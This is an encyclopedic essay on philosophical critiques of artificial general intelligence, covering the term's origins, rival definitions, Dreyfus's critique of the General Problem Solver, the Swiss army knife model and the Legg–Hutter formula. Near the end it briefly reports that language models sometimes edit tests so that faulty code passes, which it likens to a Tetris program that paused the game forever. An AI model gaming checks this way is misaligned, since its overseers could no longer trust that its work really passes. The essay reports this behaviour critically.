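# Philosophical Critiques of the Concept of Artificial General Intelligence

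## What AGI means and what critics say is wrong with the concept

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that humans can. It contrasts with narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, governments mention it in their strategy papers, and by September 2026 some industry leaders were saying it had arrived.

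Critics in philosophy, cognitive science and AI research disagree about what is wrong with the concept of AGI. Some object to the term, some doubt that it refers to anything, some criticize the evidence, and others hold that nobody can build AGI. These objections call for different replies, and a critic can't always hold all of them consistently.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* while writing about arms races. He described AI systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. He added that such systems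 need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the phrase to the mid-20th century, which fits the ambition to build such a machine but probably not the phrase itself.

The phrase spread later, from a book title. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled that he found this title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

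In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using "strong AI", the rival label used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to a system like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. And philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. But psychologists had argued over g for most of a century, so the echo tied the new name to an old dispute. He kept the term while acknowledging its other weaknesses, that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

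Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". In her view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, although some of the "narrow" projects, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

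### Four families of definition

Most of the definitions now in use belong to one of these families:

- Matching humans at cognitive tasks: an AGI can do what a human mind can do, or, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has it in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, it has the full cognitive range of the human brain.
- Doing economically valuable work: an AGI outperforms humans at most of the work that people pay for, which is close to the wording of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.
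- Achieving goals in many environments: a system is intelligent to the degree that it can reach its goals across a wide range of surroundings, a formula of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.
- Learning new skills efficiently: a system is intelligent to the degree that it picks up unfamiliar skills from little experience, the approach of the AI researcher François Chollet.

An AI system could plausibly prove theorems that most mathematicians can't, yet retain nothing from one session to the next. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and one of the abilities it tests is long-term memory storage, the capability to keep learning new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists a score of zero on that ability for both OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

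The theorem-prover that forgets everything between sessions fails if AGI means doing the cognitive tasks that humans can do, since any adult can remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday. It might pass a definition based on economic value if firms can split most paid work into pieces that fit inside one session and give the system its notes each morning. The Legg–Hutter formula measures intelligence by degree and sets no threshold, so the verdict depends on how much weight goes to environments where memory helps. Chollet's approach measures how quickly a system learns something new, so the theorems hardly count, as the ability to prove them may come from an enormous amount of training. It's also not obvious that the system has learned a new skill if it loses that skill overnight.

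A single score can also hide gaps in ability. *A Definition of AGI* combines its results into a score from 0% to 100%, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that averaging lets great strength in one ability make up for the absence of another.

Executives also use different definitions of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, putting himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had by then said that AGI already existed, but he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Both could be right because they are describing different things. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI is here, near or possible to people using different definitions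 without saying so.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort the definitions more finely, by nine choices that anyone writing one has to face. Economic value is one of them, and generality is another. Some of the rest are easy to overlook:

- whether the machine must do physical tasks, as in the "coffee test", which asks it to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee;
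- whether it must think in a humanlike way, or only the results count;
- whether to compare it with one person or, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom also does, with the combined ability of humanity;
- whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having, or only reaching the goals that somebody has set.

The remaining choices are whether the definition must be measurable, which benchmarks it should include, and whether to use g from psychology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that evidence alone doesn't settle these choices, because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. This seems to explain why there are so many definitions, but it is a weaker reason to doubt measurement, since "healthy" is also a thick concept and doctors still learn a lot from measuring blood pressure.

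### How the meaning moved

*Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024), a survey of the disagreement published in *Science*, begins with failed forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine within three to eight years that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Researchers then found that winning at chess is much easier to automate than folding laundry, and the definition of AGI narrowed in response to cover only "cognitive tasks".

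Mitchell's main theme is that AI researchers and cognitive scientists understand intelligence differently. Many AI researchers treat it as optimisation, so that an agent is more intelligent the better it reaches a given goal, and some of them infer that a machine could increase its own intelligence by rewriting its software. Most cognitive scientists, according to Mitchell, would deny that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale. They see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to an evolutionary niche, and many doubt that it can exist without a body and the company of other people. Mitchell left open whether AGI is a coherent concept. In August 2026 she was still discussing how to build better measures of machine cognition, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*

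The appeal to human cognition is a weaker objection to AGI than it looks. Human intelligence relies on bodies and cultures, but that is evidence about people, and a machine might get the same results by another route, as Gubrud had allowed. Mitchell's historical point is harder to dismiss. Scholars once predicted that chess, translation or conversation would require general human-level intelligence, and each time they were wrong. Their record is a reason to doubt anyone who says today that only an AGI could do a particular task.

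In their February 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a harsher account of the same drift. They hold that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people have since weakened it to mean economic output or benchmark scores, often as commercial incentives grew. Their account fairly describes what Goertzel and his colleagues wanted, but it oversimplifies the history of the phrase, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in mines, factories and cockpits.

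By September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the term had also come to imply superhuman ability as well as generality, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. Musser distinguishes generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. AGI can therefore have arrived years ago by some older definitions, even though today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Musser also notes that researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines outside it, whereas the leading laboratories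 are now trying to erase it.

Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI came with language. He argues that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a machine able to do it can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. In humans, language and reasoning are more separate, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no such clean separation. But a machine that can be asked to do almost anything may still be far from succeeding at it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, doesn't call language models "general", for a reason close to Chollet's. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned much better from it. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

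### Four complaints

Critics say that the term "AGI" is vague, that it refers to nothing real, that nobody can test claims that use it, and that AGI is impossible. They often fail to separate these objections. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write in a single sentence that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that it refers to no particular imminent technology. But a vague word can still refer to something. "Bald" is vague because no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, yet some people are clearly bald.

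"AGI" is vague in this way and also ambiguous, because people use it to mean different things. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes the phrase "human-level". People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with a machine, so the phrase has no fixed point of reference. However, the paper requires a mathematically meaningful property, a standard that "tall" would also fail. Vagueness causes the most trouble in borderline cases, and the best systems in 2026 seem to be among them.

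The usual remedy is an operational definition, which fixes a term by the test or measurement that decides whether it applies. A fairground ride defines "big enough" this way when it requires a child's head to reach a painted line. Alan Turing offered an operational definition when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. But such a test can have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. The painted line is valid only if the children who reach it are the ones the safety bar will hold. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably do much else that lawyers do, but Mitchell told Scientific American that the same score from a machine doesn't support the same inference, because such tests fail to separate flexible ability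 from the recycling of training data. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote a century ago that "intelligence is what the tests test", a definition that can't be wrong but gives nobody a reason to care about the score.

Some critics say AGI refers to nothing real because there is no general intelligence, the supposed single capacity behind success at many different tasks. Philosophers would ask whether general intelligence is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature and supports explanation and prediction. Gold is a natural kind, and someone who learns that a ring is pure gold can predict its density and melting point, and that it won't rust. Weeds are grouped together because gardeners don't want them, so a botanist can infer almost nothing about how a plant grows from the fact that it is a weed. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley,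 told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other, as when the flexibility that makes young children fast learners also makes them poor planners.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that factor analysis, the statistical method behind the g factor, shows only that a common cause is one possible explanation of the correlations between test scores. Other arrangements of causes could produce the same correlations, so the g factor doesn't refute Gopnik. The trade-offs she describes don't settle the question either. They count against a perfectly general mind, which Goertzel never claimed, but they allow one system to be more general than another.

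Whether a claim about AGI can be tested depends on how people use the term. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. For example, waiting at the stop could refute "the last bus leaves at 23:40", but not "a bus will come eventually". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that Huang and Brockman named no definition, test or threshold when they spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026. More data won't settle a claim like that. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. Speakers can fix this problem themselves by saying beforehand what result would prove them wrong.

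The claim that AGI is impossible is much more ambitious, and it requires a clear concept of AGI. Physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine because they know exactly what one would have to do, but nobody could prove in the same way that a machine will never be splendid, because "splendid" has no exact definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that people who deny that AGI is possible already assume that somebody could define it. So a critic who holds that "AGI" picks out no property at all cannot also prove that no machine can have that property. Such a critic could still take a definition from AGI's proponents and show that nothing could satisfy it, but the proof would cover only that definition.

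Denying that general intelligence is real also doesn't imply that AGI is impossible. Even if Gopnik is right that no single capacity lies behind success at many tasks, engineers might still build a machine that combines thousands of specialized skills and can run the mine and fly the airplane. That machine would meet Gubrud's definition and put the miners and pilots out of work. Anyone who thinks it can't be built needs an argument about what machines can do.

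## Hubert Dreyfus and the General Problem Solver

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus set out his views on what machines can do in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. The paper appeared more than thirty years before the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". One of its targets was a program called the General Problem Solver. Dreyfus thought the program performed poorly, but his more interesting claim was that problem solving, however general, is the wrong description of what intelligent people do. If he was right, improving the program would not have brought it any closer to human intelligence.

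### How the program worked

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes a later program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which used means–ends analysis. GPS compares its current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operation yet, making the operation applicable becomes a new and ideally smaller problem. The programmer supplies the objects, the permitted operations and a table that matches differences to operations.

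An online summary of the program, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces a short proof in logical symbols. In ordinary words, the program starts from "it is raining, and if Paul isn't home then Quinn is" and has to reach "Quinn or Paul is home, and it is raining". Most people see at once that the second follows from the first. GPS got there like this:

1. The start puts the rain first and the goal puts it last. For a difference in order, the table offers a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and". The result is "if Paul isn't home then Quinn is, and it is raining".
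2. The halves about rain now match, but the other half has "if … then" where the goal has "or". GPS tries a rule that trades "or" for "and". That rule needs a statement with one of those words in it, so GPS would first have to remove the "if … then", which is the problem it already had. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one before.
3. GPS tries another rule, which turns "if not this, then that" into "this or that". It now has "Paul or Quinn is home, and it is raining".
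4. Only the order of the names differs. GPS swaps them, finds that the result is identical to the goal, and stops.

The whole trace takes sixteen goals and subgoals. The routine that handles them contains nothing specific to logic. Given other objects and operations, the same routine solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. "General" referred to this separation of the method from the subject matter, a fairly modest claim.

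Newell and Simon also made less modest claims. In 1957 Simon said that within the visible future the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". That is close to a definition of AGI. By 1961 he and Newell called GPS a rather good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. They also concluded from their work on it that the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person is the product of a finite set of determinate laws.

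### What the transcripts left out

Brey (2001) recounts that RAND found Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and recruited him to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon's group. Dreyfus concluded that the group had shown that computers could solve specific types of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

Part of Dreyfus's evidence came from Newell and Simon's data. They had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and then compared the transcripts with GPS's steps. They reported five discrepancies for one subject. In one case, the subject applied both forms of a rule at once, where GPS took a separate cycle for each. In another, he realised that his next step would only undo an earlier one, and went back to correct the earlier one. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this, and suggested giving the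 program some hindsight about its actions. Dreyfus compared them to the ancient astronomers who kept adding epicycles to save Ptolemy's system. He also asked whether Galileo could have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. This standard seems too harsh, since hardly any theory in psychology would meet it.

His second piece of evidence is much stronger. To explain how people plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that first solves a simplified version of a problem and then fills in the details. They sorted the twelve operations of their logic into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes, and four "inessential" ones, such as changing the order of two terms. The program simplified a problem by ignoring the inessential operations. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done the sorting themselves, before the program ran. Most of the intelligence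 that the Paul and Quinn puzzle requires is in seeing that order doesn't matter, which leaves only one real step to take.

Dreyfus made a similar point about chess. A player in one of the transcripts notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", which programs could do. According to Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves, human players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Simon thought that the player must be searching unconsciously, guided by good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the unconscious search doesn't continue until the best move occurs to the player. He thought that cues from all over the board make part of it look promising, though the player never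 considers them one by one. He borrowed a name for this marginal awareness from the psychologist William James, who wrote of the "fringes of consciousness".

### Deciding what is relevant

In a formal puzzle, someone has already decided which facts are relevant. Dreyfus thought that outside such puzzles, identifying the relevant facts became a problem in principle. In his example of betting on horses, a bettor normally considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to these facts might beat the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. If the machine checks every fact that could matter, it never finishes, and if it excludes some beforehand, it will sometimes miss the decisive one.

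The example proves less than Dreyfus wanted. A bettor who has never heard about the allergy can't use it either, and people often miss decisive facts. But once somebody mentions the goldenrod, people can recognise that it matters even though it was on nobody's list, which a program with a fixed list can't do.

Language raises the same difficulty. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who had turned against its more ambitious goals. In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and that giving the machine a universal encyclopedia was a fantasy because the facts people know are in some sense infinite. Dreyfus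 added that even a machine with all those facts couldn't search them in time.

An obvious reply is to write another program that decides what is relevant, and Simon's group reportedly hoped to have GPS work on the problem of improving itself. Dreyfus answered that this second program would also have to distinguish the essential from the inessential. Either a programmer makes the distinction for it, or it needs a third program, and so on indefinitely. In his view, people escape the regress because they start from needs that are often vague. For example, someone comes home feeling that something is wrong, and realises a minute later that the fridge has stopped humming. The problem "the fridge is broken" didn't exist until then, so GPS couldn't have started work on it any earlier.

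### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed the field's confidence on a single belief, that thinking must consist of simple, determinate operations. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, divided this belief into four assumptions and gave each of them a chapter:

- The biological assumption is that neurons work like on/off switches, so that the brain is already a kind of digital computer.
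- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies rules to pieces of information, whatever the neurons are doing.
- The epistemological assumption is that someone could write down rules that reproduce everything people know, even if people don't follow such rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which a symbol can represent independently of the others.

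Dreyfus held that AI researchers needed at least one of these assumptions, and that they treated them as axioms when they were hypotheses. The biological assumption was the easiest to attack, because physiologists had found that nerve cells add up incoming signals by degrees before they fire, and by the early 1970s few researchers still defended it. The epistemological assumption is harder to reject. Equations describe how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, and a computer can solve them step by step, which suggests that a computer could simulate a person in the same way. Dreyfus had answered in his RAND paper that the solution doesn't reach equilibrium by solving equations. Likewise, a computer that simulated the chemistry of a brain would be processing facts about chemicals, and the simulation would not reveal the rules by which a chess player spots a rook.

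Dreyfus drew his alternative from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies lived experience. Martin Heidegger had argued that people mostly don't encounter the world as a collection of objects with properties. A carpenter at work doesn't think about her hammer's weight and length. She understands it through its use in driving nails to build a roof that will give people shelter. Maurice Merleau-Ponty added that the body has a practised hold on its surroundings that people can't put into words. A person reaching for a cup, for example, doesn't calculate the angle of her elbow. Dreyfus concluded that skilled action depends on background understanding, made up of skills and a familiarity with the world that people do not store as rules or facts. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote in the preface to Dreyfus's book that it presents digital computers as "limited not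 so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

On this view, "general problem solving" is a misdescription of intelligence as well as a hard goal. GPS worked on problems that somebody had already formulated, and Dreyfus thought that intelligence lay mostly in formulating them. If he was right that formulating a problem isn't a search at all, no amount of progress in solving formulated problems would give a program that ability. In the RAND paper, he compared the field's claims of progress to a man climbing a tree and claiming to be on his way to the moon.

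The regress argument shows that a sense of relevance can't come from stacking planning programs on top of one another, but it doesn't rule out a computer getting one some other way. Brains stop the regress somehow, and Dreyfus accepted that the brain very probably obeys physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, deny that it could.) So his argument leaves room for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. He dismissed simulation as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. The difference between what he thought impossible in principle and what he thought hopeless in practice became important later.

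### Papert, a chess match and the neural networks

Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do something just because he could not imagine how one could. Papert thought a few such errors would be tolerable in an otherwise serious text, and said he wrote at length to show that Dreyfus made them more than occasionally. He also found Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess completely muddled.

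Papert was right about chess. Dreyfus argued that a checkers program can follow all the possibilities up to twenty moves ahead, while in chess they multiply too fast. But this is a difference of degree, as Dreyfus half admitted before calling it a difference in kind "in practice", and what is practical changes as computers get faster. The accusation also fits Bar-Hillel's claim about imaginable programs, which Dreyfus quoted with approval. It fits the regress argument less well, because there Dreyfus gave a reason for his conclusion beyond a failure of imagination.

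Papert also arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus had mocked the Newell, Shaw and Simon program for losing to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, but he lost to Mac Hack, and a computing bulletin ran a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". He protested that he had never said a computer would never play chess. In the RAND paper he had written that no program of the time could play even amateur chess. But he had also written that there will "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", though he called this only a practical objection. The match proved little about his theory, because Dreyfus was no master and Mac Hack won by counting out. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov thirty years later was more damaging, because it showed that enough counting out could replace human-style zeroing in, at least in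 chess.

The most common objection today is that Dreyfus refuted only symbolic AI, which represents the world in explicit symbols and rules. He and his brother later described two rival schools. One modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic, while the other modeled it on learning, used statistics, and tried to simulate the interactions of neurons. The critique of GPS applies to the first school and perhaps not at all to the second. Dreyfus could reply that he had said as much in 1965, when he quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual parts don't carry out simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network well, but Shannon and Dreyfus both expected a different kind of computer from the digital ones that run today's neural networks.

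By 2007 Dreyfus was saying of symbolic AI, "I figure I won and it's over." That year he also argued that some researchers who had taken his side and tried to build AI on Heidegger's ideas had failed because they weren't Heideggerian enough. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT reacted to their surroundings without an internal map, but Dreyfus objected that they reacted to fixed features and never learned that something new mattered. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by dealing with things according to their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Dreyfus objected that the programmers had settled the roles beforehand, the same complaint he had made about the eight essential operations. He was more hopeful about the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who modelled the brain as a system that each experience reshapes as a whole. Even so, Dreyfus thought that a machine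 would find the same things significant as people do only if it had a model of a body much like theirs, with their needs, pleasures, pains and culture, and he doubted that anyone could build such a model.

### The Swiss army knife

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, make a related case without most of this theory. They ask what a machine would have to be able to do to count as having human-level intelligence, and they think many AI researchers answer this question badly. They take no position on whether human-level AI is possible, and they don't care whether a machine works the way a brain does.

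Hasselberger and Lott describe a "Swiss army knife model", which treats general intelligence as a large collection of separate abilities. On this model, AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, is a little closer to human intelligence than a program that plays only one game. They find the same idea in Nick Bostrom's definition of human-level AI as matching a typical person in all practically important domains, and in the Microsoft researchers' argument that GPT-4 shows signs of general intelligence. Others had already objected that a collection of skills isn't enough. Murray Shanahan, for example, adds common sense and creativity, and cites a crow that bent a wire into a tool for getting food. Hasselberger and Lott agree, but find these terms almost as vague as "general intelligence". They also think Shanahan leaves out how people work out what their ends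 are. The crow found a new means to an end it already had, whereas someone who sets out to host a good party has to decide along the way what would make this party a good one.

Hasselberger and Lott distinguish efficient task-completion from intelligent engagement in activity. Efficient task-completion means reaching the result that defines success in a narrow activity, such as checkmate in chess. Intelligent engagement means judging when, where, how and why to do the activity at all, given the situation and everything else one might be doing. Their example of task-completion without intelligence is a man who cooks an excellent omelet but refuses to leave the stove while his house burns down. They point out that AlphaZero would likewise keep playing superb Go while the building that housed its servers burned. They also mention a program that was supposed to master Tetris but learned to pause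 the game forever so that it could never lose.

If general intelligence is modeled as a Swiss army knife, with a separate blade for each task, something must decide which blade to open and when to put the knife away, and that can't be another blade. This is Dreyfus's regress applied to what a system does rather than how it stores knowledge, so the objection that Dreyfus attacked only symbolic AI doesn't answer it. It's a fair criticism of anyone who measures AGI by counting tasks. A defender of the model could still reply that a machine might learn to choose between tasks, whether or not that ability belongs on the list.

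Intelligent engagement also seems to conflate noticing the fire and turning off the stove with having a life in which the fire matters. Hasselberger and Lott do ask for the latter when they say that people judge each activity against their friendships, their work and the rest of their lives. They conclude that common sense is continuous with wisdom, so the real goal of AI research should be wise machines. But a visiting plumber can act sensibly when a stranger's kitchen catches fire without knowing anything about the stranger's life plans. And people often fail even to notice and respond to danger, which is the easier of the two. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice the plane descending into the Everglades.

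### What language models do to these arguments

A language model learns from text by adjusting billions of numbers. People don't write rules about pens and toy boxes for it, and they couldn't find such rules by reading the numbers. Yet current models routinely understand Bar-Hillel's sentence. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do this, and Dreyfus was wrong in making a broader claim. The RAND paper includes a table that sorts intelligent activities into four areas and gives the kind of program that could handle each. Dreyfus entered "None" for the "non-formal" area, which includes riddles, translation between natural languages, the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, and problems whose structure the solver has to find.

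The case that language models refute him rests on that table, and on the machines that have overtaken it being digital, with no bodies and no bodily needs such as hunger. It is a strong case against his predictions and the importance he gave to the body. It also answers his practical objection. He had conceded that a digital computer could imitate a device that doesn't work by explicit rules, but thought the calculation would take far too long. A neural network on ordinary chips is such an imitation, although not of a brain in any detail, and the calculation has proved practical.

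The case that language models vindicate Dreyfus rests on how they succeeded. Researchers spent decades trying to write common sense down as facts and rules, but success came from training on examples, which is how Dreyfus said people learn non-formal activities. Language models are general because they have absorbed so much subject matter, whereas GPS got its generality from a method that contained none. Even in chess, AlphaZero's neural network picks out promising moves and a search then examines them, which is close to zeroing in followed by counting out. So Dreyfus looks right about the psychological assumption and about the method of GPS. Whether he was right about the epistemological assumption depends on what "rules" means. Nobody has written down rules about the world that capture what people know, but the arithmetic inside a language model also consists of rules, and it captures a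 great deal of that knowledge.

One could defend the importance of the body by arguing that language models borrow their background from the people with bodies who wrote the text. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding. On the Artificial Way of Considering Human Understanding* instead follows Dreyfus in comparing symbolic AI with neural networks, then treats language models as a distinct alternative among the networks and uses the later Heidegger's view of language to explain them. This is probably a better approach for a follower of Heidegger than insisting that the models understand nothing. If much of the background that people share is present in how they talk, a machine trained on their talk could acquire a lot of it without having a body. Dreyfus could then make only the weaker claim that some of the background is missing from the text, and the places to look for it are physical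 skills and situations that nobody has written about.

Long tasks test a model's judgment of relevance better than single questions do. By 2026 language models could work for hours on a programming job, deciding which files to open, which error messages to ignore and when to give up on an approach. No one can list beforehand everything that might matter in a large program, so this work is closer to the horse race than to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. But people often write the instructions, choose the tools and define success, and when they do, they do part of the zeroing in, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did when they sorted their twelve operations. Researchers should be able to measure how large that part is by giving a model the same job with less and less preparation and seeing how quickly its results get worse. On Dreyfus's view, the results should collapse once nobody has structured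 the problem. If they decline about as slowly as a new employee's would, that would be strong evidence against his claim that computers can't find the problem for themselves.

The same jobs test Hasselberger and Lott's distinction. Almost any language model will say that a person whose house is on fire should forget the omelet, so models can now recognize what matters in a described situation. Acting on it in the middle of a task is harder. A model may stop and report that the feature it has to build would delete customers' data, which shows the kind of judgement the omelet-maker lacked. But models also sometimes edit a test so that faulty code passes, a trick similar to the one in the Tetris example. The mixed results so far suggest that the practical half of intelligent engagement comes in degrees and can improve with training. Better performance wouldn't show that a model has a life of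 its own that its tasks fit into. Hasselberger and Lott would have to require such a life in order to deny human-level intelligence to a machine that reliably leaves the stove when it should, and they would have to explain why that requirement belongs in a definition of intelligence.

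## Two definitions that give intelligence a score

Hasselberger and Lott object to treating intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, but anyone who wants to measure it has to choose a set of tasks and decide how much each one counts. Two proposals make these choices unusually explicit. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a battery of tests for ten human abilities. Each proposal produces a single score, and critics say that equally reasonable weights would produce a different one. They are right, but the objection matters far more for some uses of the scores than for others.

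### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Nearly all describe an individual who has to succeed at something in surroundings he or she doesn't fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed them into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

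In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Nobody tells the agent what its goal is. It has to work that out from the rewards, much as a dog does when its owner trains it with treats. The agent's score is

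Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

and the symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
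- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has a very high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 13 bits to describe counts one eighth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

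There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simple patterns.

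The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue plays superb chess but gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it gains some reward in almost every environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every possible environment at once and could not run on any computer. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They suspected that a human might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. That makes the formula an odd basis for a definition of AGI as human-level intelligence.

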